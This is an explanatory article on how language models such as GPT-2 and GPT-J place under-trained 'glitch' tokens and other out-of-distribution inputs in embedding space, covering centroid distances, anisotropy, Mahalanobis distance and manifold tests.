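# How language models represent out-of-distribution inputs in their embedding space

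## Token embeddings and what makes an input out of distribution

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces that text is split into, and they can be whole words, fragments of words, single characters or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and stores one embedding for each. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

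An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. For text, this usually means an odd topic or a garbled sentence. Embeddings add a geometric sense, because they are points in a space of several hundred to several thousand dimensions, where distances can be measured. A token's embedding may be a point that training rarely adjusted. An experimenter can also give the model a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Researchers encountered both cases in 2023, mostly in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 with public weights.

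### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the network. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words. The procedure starts from single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text into a new symbol, and repeats. In the paper's toy example, the text has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the first merges produce "lo", "low" and a word-final "er". The tokenizer can then split "lower", which was not among the four, into "low" and "er". The number of merges is the only setting, and the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

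The old symbols stay in the vocabulary after a merge, and some of them end up with nothing to do. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar" in a footnote: every occurrence in their text had become part of "safeguard", so the shorter symbol survived as an entry that no longer occurred anywhere. They saw no such symbol at test time and thought the problem easy to fix. In large web vocabularies it is more common. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found fragments of this sort in GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance " TheNitrome", a leftover from the username " TheNitromeFan". (The space at the front belongs to the token.)

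*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, whose tokenizer merges bytes instead of characters. Any text can be represented with the 256 possible byte values, so the tokenizer can encode any string. Its vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and GPT-3 and GPT-J use the same one.

The embedding matrix is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and embedding a token means copying out its row. Each row is a vector with 768 components in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in GPT-J and, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, 12,288 in GPT-3.

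The rows start as random numbers, and how far training moves each one depends on how often its token appears. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) point out in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* that a row receives no gradient (the signal used to update it) unless its token is in the current batch of training text. They studied the effect in saved checkpoints of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They sorted the thousand most frequent words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances among the words in each group at the random start and at the end of training. Only the hundred most common words had lost all correlation with their random start. The other nine hundred are also common, so most of the vocabulary seems to keep some trace of its initial numbers, and tokens that almost never occur are the extreme case.

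### From vectors to a prediction

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the vector at each position in the text that starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention copies information from one position's stream into another's, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. A token can therefore affect other positions only through attention.

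Before a sublayer takes its input from the stream, the model standardises that input by layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $d$ components,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i .$$

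The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ separately for each component. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero when the components are nearly equal. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as an example. The vector (1, 2, 3, 6), for instance, has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so before gain and bias it becomes (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). The vector (100, 200, 300, 600) gives the same result. Ba and colleagues prove that multiplying any single input by a positive constant leaves the normalised output unchanged.

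So a sublayer receives a vector's direction after mean subtraction, but almost no information about its length. This matters for experiments with vectors hundreds of times longer than any token embedding. The residual stream keeps the original length, because GPT-2 and its relatives normalise only the copy that goes into each sublayer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) describes normalisation between layers as essential to virtually all language models of this type, but argues that a trained model can do without it.

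After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and compares it with the output matrix, which also has a row for every token. It multiplies the vector with each row, component by component, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This setting, called temperature zero in commercial models, in principle gives the same answer every time.

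Some models, such as GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use a single "tied" matrix for input and output embeddings. Others, such as GPT-J, Pythia, OLMo and Llama 3, are untied and keep two separate matrices. This choice determines what happens to the embedding of a token that never occurs in training. Every training step adjusts the whole output matrix, because the model learns to give low probability to all the tokens that did not come next. As Land and Bartolo explain, this pushes the rows of unseen tokens in much the same direction, away from the model's average output vector. In a tied model, this also moves their input embeddings. In an untied model, the input row stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay. The rule that an absent token gets no gradient therefore holds strictly only for untied models, which include both models that Papadimitriou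 and Prince studied.

### What can be unusual about an input

An input can be unusual because it contains a token that is in the vocabulary but hardly appeared in training. This usually happens because developers build the tokenizer first, from a smaller body of text that differs from the one they later train the model on. Land and Bartolo found more of these under-trained tokens when the two texts matched less closely. They tested the 2% of tokens in each model that looked most suspicious. They confirmed 67 as under-trained in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on text less like the tokenizer's. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's training dataset, had 10. OLMo, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 178.

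The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which looks like a Reddit username. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models have the same vocabulary entry for it. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on both the tokenizer and the training set, and can't be determined from the string alone. Land and Bartolo reserve the stricter term "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence of no occurrences in the training data. The popular term "glitch token" is looser, because it describes how a model behaves when given the token, whatever the cause.

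Typed text can't produce a vector that belongs to no token, because the lookup only returns rows of the embedding matrix. An experimenter has to insert one directly. The simplest example is the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings. When Watkins put GPT-J's centroid where a word should be and asked for a definition, the model produced "a person who is not a member of a group". GPT-J was not trained on that vector, but the output was still a grammatical, dictionary-style definition. The original posts call vectors that belong to no token "nokens".

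An input can also be out of distribution because ordinary tokens appear in an unusual order. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on eight collections of text that it had not trained on, and it beat the best earlier results on seven. The exception was the One Billion Word benchmark, whose compilers had shuffled the sentences. GPT-2's perplexity there was 42.2, compared with 21.8 for the best earlier system (higher perplexity means worse prediction). Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the shuffling and partly to the size of the benchmark's training set, which the earlier systems could use.

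Shuffled text looks normal at the embedding layer. In the middle of a passage, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same rows of the embedding matrix, so any statistic computed from those rows, such as vector length, distance from the centroid or distance to the nearest neighbour, is the same for both. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position in the text, but that vector doesn't depend on the neighbouring words. The two phrases begin to differ in substance only when attention combines information from different positions. A check on embedding geometry will therefore pass any scramble of common words. Detecting scrambled text requires looking at later layers or at the probabilities the model gives to each next token.

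### The discovery of 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across broken tokens by accident while developing a way to search for prompts that make a chosen completion likely. The search moved through embedding space in small steps and relied on related tokens lying near one another. To investigate this, they ran k-means clustering on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The algorithm divides the points into a set number of clusters and places a centre at the mean of each. The clusters mostly made sense, but when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a representative word, they kept getting the same handful of strings: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". Most of the time, the string did not belong to the cluster whose centre it was nearest to.

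In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, many of these tokens lie near the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is about 1.003 away. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors and so lay near the origin.

Web searches turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them and found that it could not repeat them. Given " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user, and it sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that many completions were almost equally probable, so that rounding errors determined which one appeared. They then tested all 50,257 tokens with requests for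 repetition and narrowed the failures down to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports a cleaner test. The prompt showed three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave a fourth string to copy. GPT-J correctly copied 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, compared with 100 of 100 English words and 100 of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The nonsense strings were at least as meaningless as "cloneembedreportprint", but the tokenizer presumably broke them into short, common pieces with well-trained embeddings. Since GPT-J copied them all, strange spelling doesn't explain its failures on the anomalous tokens, and the likely cause is those tokens' individual embeddings.

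Watkins had found a direction in GPT-J's embedding space for each first letter, and subtracting it from a word's embedding could make the model misname the word's first letter. He then tested whether the word kept its meaning. After small shifts, GPT-J still defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike, but with larger shifts the definition changed, eventually becoming a person who belongs to some group. Shifts in random directions had the same effect. In *Mapping the semantic void*, posted in December 2023, he asked GPT-J to define random points at set distances from the centroid, from inside the cloud of tokens to far beyond it. He had no explanation for the answers. *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, posted in April 2024, extended the experiment to fifteen other open models and reported many of the same oddly specific outputs.

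Anyone with a model's weights can calculate where an unusual input lies among the token embeddings, but finding out how the model responds to it takes prompts and some way to judge the replies. Results from GPT-2 XL are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Rumbelow and Watkins's suggestion that closeness to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat. The anomalous tokens in GPT-2 XL are among the farthest from the centroid, and the nearest are everyday ones like " It" and " That", yet the model copied only 43 of the 85 anomalous tokens and 98 of 100 ordinary words. It did repeat anomalous tokens better than GPT-J, as their suggestion would predict, but the two models also differ in size, in training data and in whether their input and output embedding matrices are tied, and this comparison cannot separate those causes.

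## Measuring where a token lies among the others

All the measurements start from a model's embedding matrix. In an untied model this has to be the input matrix, because the output matrix holds different vectors. The matrix often has more rows than the tokenizer has entries, since developers round the number of rows up to suit the hardware. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), for instance, used GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, but gave its models 50,304 rows. The 47 extra rows are padding, and an experimenter should drop them before averaging. They would barely change the average, but they could displace real tokens in a list of the most unusual ones, even though no text ever contains them.

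The next step is to compute the centroid. For $V$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_V$,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i .$$

Every token counts once, however often it occurs in text, so " the" has no more weight than " SolidGoldMagikarp". Each token then gets a norm, a distance from the centroid and a cosine to the centroid:

$$n_i = \lVert e_i\rVert, \qquad r_i = \lVert e_i-\mu\rVert, \qquad c_i = \frac{e_i\cdot\mu}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert} .$$

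The norm is the distance from the origin. The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points in the same direction as the centroid's and 0 if the two are at right angles. The law of cosines links the three numbers,

$$r_i^2 = n_i^2 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,n_i\lVert\mu\rVert\,c_i ,$$

so once the centroid is known, the norm and the distance determine the cosine, and the norm and the cosine determine the distance. The distance and the cosine don't always determine the norm, because the equation can have two positive solutions for it. Computing all three separately is worthwhile in any case, as a cheap way to catch bugs.

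Each of these measures captures only part of a token's position. Two tokens with the same norm can lie on opposite sides of the space, and two at the same distance from the centroid can be near-duplicates or have nothing in common. The cosine ignores length, so it stays the same when a vector is doubled.

### The figures for GPT-J

*Mapping the semantic void* reports that the centroid of GPT-J's token embeddings has a norm of 1.718 in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. Most tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from the centroid, and their norms are near 2. About 1,000 tokens are closer to the centroid than 0.9, some as close as 0.06, and about 500 are farther than 1.1, up to 1.3. The remaining 97% or so lie in the token zone between 0.9 and 1.1. Watkins's follow-up, *Mapping the semantic void II*, gives 95%, so these counts are approximate.

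The three typical values fit Pythagoras's theorem: $1.718^2 + 1^2 = 3.95$, whose square root is 1.99. This is less of a discovery than it looks. Write each embedding as the centroid plus an offset, $e_i = \mu + z_i$. Then

$$\lVert e_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert z_i\rVert^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot z_i ,$$

and the last term averages to zero over the vocabulary, because offsets from a mean cancel out. The relation therefore holds on average for any set of points whatever. It confirms that the figures are consistent with one another, but says nothing about the shape of the cloud.

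What does say something is that the relation holds approximately for single tokens, which means that each offset is nearly at right angles to the direction of the centroid. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, a token's norm and cosine would follow from its distance alone:

| Distance from centroid | Expected norm | Expected cosine to centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 1.72 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.96 |
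| 0.9 | 1.94 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.99 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 2.04 | 0.84 |
| 1.3 | 2.15 | 0.80 |

Watkins reports that the actual norms run from 1.74 to 2.24, close to the range in the table. The norm is evidently a weak detector of odd tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, 94% below the typical distance, but its norm should be only 14% below the typical norm.

### Right angles and midpoints

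In so many dimensions, chance alone would produce offsets at nearly right angles. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, calls two vectors $\varepsilon$-almost orthogonal if their cosine lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any angle from 84 to 96 degrees qualifies. Two random directions in GPT-J's space would fall outside that range only if their cosine were more than six standard deviations from zero.

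If the offsets of two tokens are also nearly perpendicular to each other, it is possible to predict how far their midpoint lies from the centroid. For offsets $a$ and $b$,

$$\left\lVert\frac{a+b}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,a\cdot b}{4} .$$

When both have length 1 and $a\cdot b = 0$, this equals one half, and the distance is 0.71.

Watkins's follow-up lets us check this. He took ten whole-word tokens, all between 0.97 and 1.07 from the centroid, and moved in ten steps along the straight line between each pair. The distance from the centroid fell to "around 0.7" near the middle. In the main text's example, " radio" and " laundry", it was 0.7509 at the midpoint. Those two tokens lie a little farther out than average, at 1.0284 and 1.0708, so the midpoint distance would be 0.742 if their offsets from the centroid were exactly perpendicular. The measured distance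 implies a cosine of 0.023 between the offsets, or an angle of 88.7 degrees. The offsets of these two unrelated words are about as close to perpendicular as two random directions would be.

In the first post, Watkins sampled ten million pairs of tokens and was puzzled to find that the distances between them fell in a surprisingly narrow range, as if there were "a kind of repulsion". Right angles also explain this, without any repulsion, because two perpendicular offsets of length 1 always end $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart.

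An ordinary token is therefore closer to the centroid than to almost any other token. A token at the centroid is only about 1 away from every token in the vocabulary, which makes it unusually close to all of them. This probably explains why Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same strings when they looked up the tokens nearest to their cluster centres. Suppose a cluster's centre lies at distance $s$ from the overall centroid. If the cluster's members are all about 1 from the centroid, they typically lie $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ from their own centre, while a token at the centroid is $s$ away. When $s$ is below 0.71, the token at the centroid is closer to the cluster's centre than a typical member is. One such token can be the nearest to many centres, although k-means assigns it to a single cluster.

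### Two shells or one cloud

Watkins described GPT-J's tokens as filling the intersection of two spherical shells, one with a radius of about 2 around the origin and the other with a radius of about 1 around the centroid. In his three-dimensional sketch, the shells span radii of 1.95 to 2.05 and 0.9 to 1.1, and they meet in roughly a torus. He thought the true shape in 4,096 dimensions would be more exotic. Watkins added a note quoting commenters' objection that if points have a Gaussian distribution in a high-dimensional space, their distances from any reference point fall in a narrow band. The same cloud therefore fills a shell around the origin, the centroid and any other point.

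A short calculation supports the reply. Suppose that the tokens come from a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction, with a typical distance of 1 from its centre. From a reference point at distance $D$ from that centre, the distances to the tokens average about $\sqrt{1+D^2}$, with a standard deviation of approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2D^2}{2d\,(1+D^2)}} .$$

For $d = 4096$ this is 0.011 at the centroid and 0.015 at the origin, and it never exceeds 0.016, however far the reference point is. From a point 10 units from the centroid, the distances to nearly all the tokens would be within a few hundredths of 10.05.

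Requiring a token to lie in both shells doesn't narrow down its position much either. The two spheres meet in a ring of points on the small sphere whose offsets from the centroid are perpendicular to the centroid's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly the whole surface of the small sphere is close to that ring. The larger shell is therefore just the smaller one measured from the origin, and Watkins's figures fit this. For perpendicular offsets, distances of 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid correspond to norms of 1.94 and 2.04, almost exactly the edges he drew for the larger shell.

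So the commenters seem right about the shells, but GPT-J's tokens don't form one plain Gaussian cloud. In such a cloud, 95% of the tokens would be within about 0.022 of the average distance from the centroid, whereas the actual band is 0.1, more than four times as wide. A Gaussian cloud could have that width if most of its variation were along about 200 directions instead of 4,096. A mixture of groups of tokens with different spreads could also have that width. But no Gaussian cloud with such a narrow band would plausibly produce a token 0.063 from its centre.

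This is also why the centroid remains the best reference point, even though shells can be drawn around any other point. A token that lies unusually far inwards is easiest to detect by its distance from the centroid. Measured from a point at distance $D$ from the centroid, every squared distance includes the constant $D^2$, which obscures most of the difference between that token and the others.

### Why the centroid is far from the origin

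The Gaussian reply assumes the centroid's position without explaining it. Random starting vectors scattered around the origin would almost cancel out when averaged, so the mean of 50,257 of them would have about 1/224 of the norm of a typical vector. But the norm of GPT-J's centroid is 0.86 of the typical norm.

This tendency to share a common direction, called anisotropy, inflates the cosines between tokens. Two GPT-J tokens whose offsets from the centroid are perpendicular still have a cosine of about 0.75 between their full embeddings, entirely because they share the centroid. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between tokens in the smallest GPT-2, which implies that the centroid's norm is roughly half that of a typical token. Cosines are therefore a better measure of whether two tokens are related when the centroid is subtracted first.

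Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, described the effect in a translation model with tied embeddings. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and the cosines between them were almost all positive, whereas vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues attributed the cone to rare words. Training moves the embedding of the correct next word towards the hidden state, the final vector from which the model makes its prediction, and moves all the other embeddings away from it. Rare words are seldom correct, so their embeddings drift away together.

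Gao and colleagues proved that if some direction points away from every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the embedding of a word that never occurs moves in that direction towards infinity. Such a direction exists exactly when the hidden states don't surround the origin, meaning that their convex hull does not contain it. Gao and colleagues argued that layer normalisation makes this very likely.

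By 2021, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk recount, later work had traced most of the anisotropy to a shift of the whole cloud of embeddings away from the origin. The cloud is spread almost evenly around its own mean, but it can look like a cone when viewed from an origin well outside it. Researchers still attributed the shift to the embeddings' shared push away from the hidden state, by then known as the "common enemy effect".

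Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that this push cannot move the centroid on its own. When the correct token is $t$, the output layer gives token $i$'s embedding the gradient

$$g_i = -(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h ,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$, and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients add up to zero. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, in which the correct one has probability 0.5 and the others have 0.3 and 0.2. Up to a common factor, the correct token moves by $0.5h$ and the others by $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$. Plain gradient descent applies the same learning rate to all of them, so the centroid stays where it was.

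Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, upsets this balance because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for embeddings this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens. If it tripled the step of the third token in the example, the moves would be $0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.6h$, and the centroid would drift away from $h$.

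To test the idea, they modified Adam so that all embeddings share one average across the whole vocabulary, and called the result Coupled Adam. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, three times for each setting. The centroid's norm was between 0.63 and 0.82 of the average token norm with standard Adam, and between 0.01 and 0.03 with Coupled Adam. For the smallest model, they also tried plain gradient descent with momentum on the embeddings. This kept the centroid near the origin too, as expected, but the model predicted text slightly worse than with Coupled Adam.

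In larger models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained once, Coupled Adam reduced the ratio from 0.40–0.45 to 0.03–0.14. The remaining shift grew with model and dataset size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying causes it, because a tied matrix also receives gradients from the input side and their derivation covers only those from the output layer.

The experiments strongly support the argument as it applies to tied models. But GPT-J is untied, so the output-layer gradients in that argument never directly reach its input matrix. Its ratio of 0.86 is still higher than any in the experiments. The tokens near the centroid are also puzzling. Under-trained tokens in an untied model should stay near their random starting points, which usually scatter around the origin, or shrink towards it. Yet " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies almost at the centroid, far from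 the origin. This would make sense if every row contained a common vector that training adjusted for all tokens at once, but that is a guess that neither Watkins nor Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested.

Claims about anisotropy also depend on the score. A common one takes a set of directions $c$ (the eigenvectors of the embedding matrix multiplied by its transpose), computes

$$Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} \exp(c\cdot e_i)$$

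for each, and divides the smallest result by the largest. A value of 1 means an even spread. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this score depends strongly on where the centroid is, whereas another, IsoScore, uses only the covariance matrix and so ignores the centroid. The same embeddings can therefore come out as anisotropic on one score and not on the other.

### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

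Distance from the centroid treats every direction alike, although embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the embeddings vary around their mean:

$$M_i = \sqrt{(e_i-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e_i-\mu)} .$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to an offset in a direction where tokens vary little. If $\Sigma$ is estimated from the same tokens, $M_i^2$ averages exactly $d$, so an ordinary GPT-J token should have an $M_i$ of around $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Mahalanobis distance can pick out a token that Euclidean distance would miss because it lies at the usual distance of 1, but in a direction that few other tokens share.

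Mahalanobis distance is much harder to estimate than plain distance. GPT-J's covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, all estimated from 50,257 tokens, and inverting it magnifies errors in the directions with the least variation, so some smoothing is usually advisable. The formula also assumes a single ellipsoidal cloud, so it can miss a token in an empty gap between clusters. Many of GPT-J's strangest tokens are at the centroid, where the score is zero and a token looks as typical as possible. One therefore has to check both ends of the ranking, as with plain distance.

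Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a token is from the closest other token, without reference to the centroid. It finds isolated tokens and near-duplicates, but it can miss odd tokens that lie close together. For example, any two tokens within 0.07 of the centroid are at most 0.14 apart, so neither looks isolated. Another complication is that an ordinary token with no close relatives may have a near-centroid token as its nearest neighbour, because that token is fairly close to everything.

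The calculation is also slow, since 50,257 tokens form about 1.26 billion pairs. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) ran the whole analysis for *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* on a desktop processor without a graphics card. It took about 12 hours per model, almost all of it spent computing the distances.

### Testing whether the cloud is smooth

Robinson and colleagues needed all those distances to test the manifold hypothesis, which much AI research takes for granted. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. It has no cusps or places where it pinches to a single point. For embeddings, the hypothesis is that the tokens are samples from a manifold without strong curvature.

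For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted how many tokens lie within a radius $r$ of it as $r$ increased. In a flat region with $k$ dimensions, the count grows in proportion to $r^k$, so the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of $r$ is a straight line with slope $k$. If the slope changed significantly, they rejected the manifold hypothesis at that token.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker assumption, that the tokens come from a fiber bundle, which allows extra dimensions at short range. A narrow strip of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional up close but like a line from farther away. Under this assumption, the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it can't rise. In GPT-2, the plot for "#" had a steady slope of about 53, while the plot for "$" bent at radii of 3.8 and 4.0. Neither bend was significant at the researchers' chosen level of 0.001.

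| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | Median dimension at smaller radii | Median dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The number of rejections is hard to interpret because, at a level of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 among 50,257 tokens and about 32 among 32,016, which is not far from the counts in the table. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, so the interpretation depends heavily on whether that correction covers all the tokens or only the several tests on each one. The strongest single result in each model should hold up either way, because its p-value is between about $5\times10^{-9}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$ and is still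 about 0.01 or less when multiplied by the number of tokens.

The tests also depend on a maximum radius, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the radius is too large, a smooth but sharply curved space could also fail the tests. So they conclude that the tokens either don't lie on a manifold or lie on one with high curvature.

Robinson and colleagues also found that the estimated dimension varies widely from token to token. In GPT-2, the middle half of the estimates at smaller radii runs from 20 to 531. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* also reports that intrinsic dimension varies across tokens, using a different measure. Tokens from a single Gaussian cloud should have fairly similar surroundings, so these results are another reason to treat the Gaussian picture as a first approximation, although Robinson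 and colleagues did not test GPT-J. Some of the estimates may be unreliable. Llemma's value of 4,096 at smaller radii is the dimension of the whole embedding space, which may mean that small balls contain too few tokens for a useful estimate.

The GPT-2 tokens that failed the manifold test are mostly ordinary words and fragments, such as " laughable", " playground" and " affect". " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not on the list. Having an irregular neighbourhood therefore seems to be different from lying unusually close to the centroid or having had little training.

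Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain these tokens to produce less stable responses. They support this with a theorem that holds for almost all transformers, though not necessarily for any particular trained one. According to the theorem, irregularities carry over into the output if the number of output tokens exceeds $2wk/d$ but not $w$, where $w$ is the length of the context window, $k$ is the dimension of a manifold that contains the tokens and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding space. With the estimates from smaller radii, Mistral and Pythia satisfy this condition, but GPT-2 narrowly fails because it would need 1,038 output tokens and its window holds 1,024. With the estimates from larger radii, all four models satisfy it. Robinson and colleagues did not run prompts to check whether the responses were less stable.

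The distances and midpoints calculated earlier in this section remain valid despite these results, because they use straight lines through the full embedding space. That space is smooth however the tokens are arranged in it, and a model can process a vector from any part of it. The results are a bigger problem for methods that follow the supposed surface of tokens. For example, a single estimate of dimension for the whole vocabulary would be misleading, and Robinson and colleagues warn that distances along the surface may not correspond to differences in meaning. Small displacements also need care, because a step of the same length can lead into a crowded region from one token and an almost empty one from another. Anyone who compares such steps should first count the neighbours of each starting token within a fixed radius.

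## Finding tokens that training barely touched

In GPT-J, the tokens nearest to the centroid of the embeddings are a good first guess at which ones hardly appeared in training, but in GPT-2 XL the nearest tokens are everyday words. A method that works for both has to start from what happens to an embedding when its token is missing from the training text, because that differs between models.

### How a token misses out on training

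Tokens that training barely touched usually result from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The tokenizer training data for StarCoder2, a family of open code models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens to their origin. Several long ones come from one document that repeats placeholder Latin to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names. Others come from a document with base-64 strings and from a Wordle program that lists words by dialect, including Swiss German. Byte-pair encoding counts pairs over the whole text, so a string can enter the vocabulary even if only one document contains it. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any single document can add to the count.

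Differences in text cleaning have a similar effect. Most of Mistral's under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return, a character that Windows puts at the end of each line. In GPT-2, all the ASCII control characters except the newline look untrained, including the tab and the carriage return. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because some program turned "\n", the code for a new line, into the letter n.

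Some tokens can't reach the model through text. Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if converting it to a string and tokenizing that string gives something else. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 of these, all manually added emoji and all clearly untrained. Developers also reserve vocabulary entries for later use, yet Land and Bartolo found that models had often been trained on some of them, such as the marker for a masked word. They suspect this is because code and tutorials about language models include such markers as ordinary text.

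### Where the embedding ends up

In an untied model, only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can change an absent token's input row. With learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and decay strength $\lambda$, its most common form leaves the row at

$$e^{(T)} = e^{(0)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx e^{(0)}\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big)$$

after $T$ steps. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1, the learning rate averages 0.00015 and training runs for 500,000 steps. The exponent is then −7.5, and the row keeps about 0.06% of its original length. Its direction does not change.

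Developers differ in how they apply weight decay to embeddings. OLMo v1.7 applies it to all of them, and its untrained rows have norms near zero. The first version of OLMo did not apply it to embeddings. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the weights that the current batch uses, so it doesn't shrink the row of a token absent from that batch. Land and Bartolo found that short vectors still indicated under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but not in the first OLMo, where they had to use the output matrix instead.

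In a model with tied embeddings, the rows of tokens absent from the training data move in the same direction. Land and Bartolo interpret this direction as a constant vector that the model also adds to the residual stream, which lets it always give these tokens very negative scores. Their rows can end up far from those of ordinary tokens, which would explain why the anomalous tokens in GPT-2 XL are among the farthest from the centroid.

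GPT-J fits neither description. If the guess in the previous section is right and all its rows share a common vector, then the row for a token absent from the training data is that vector plus a small random remainder, so it lies almost at the centroid. Without the shared vector, the row would lie near the origin.

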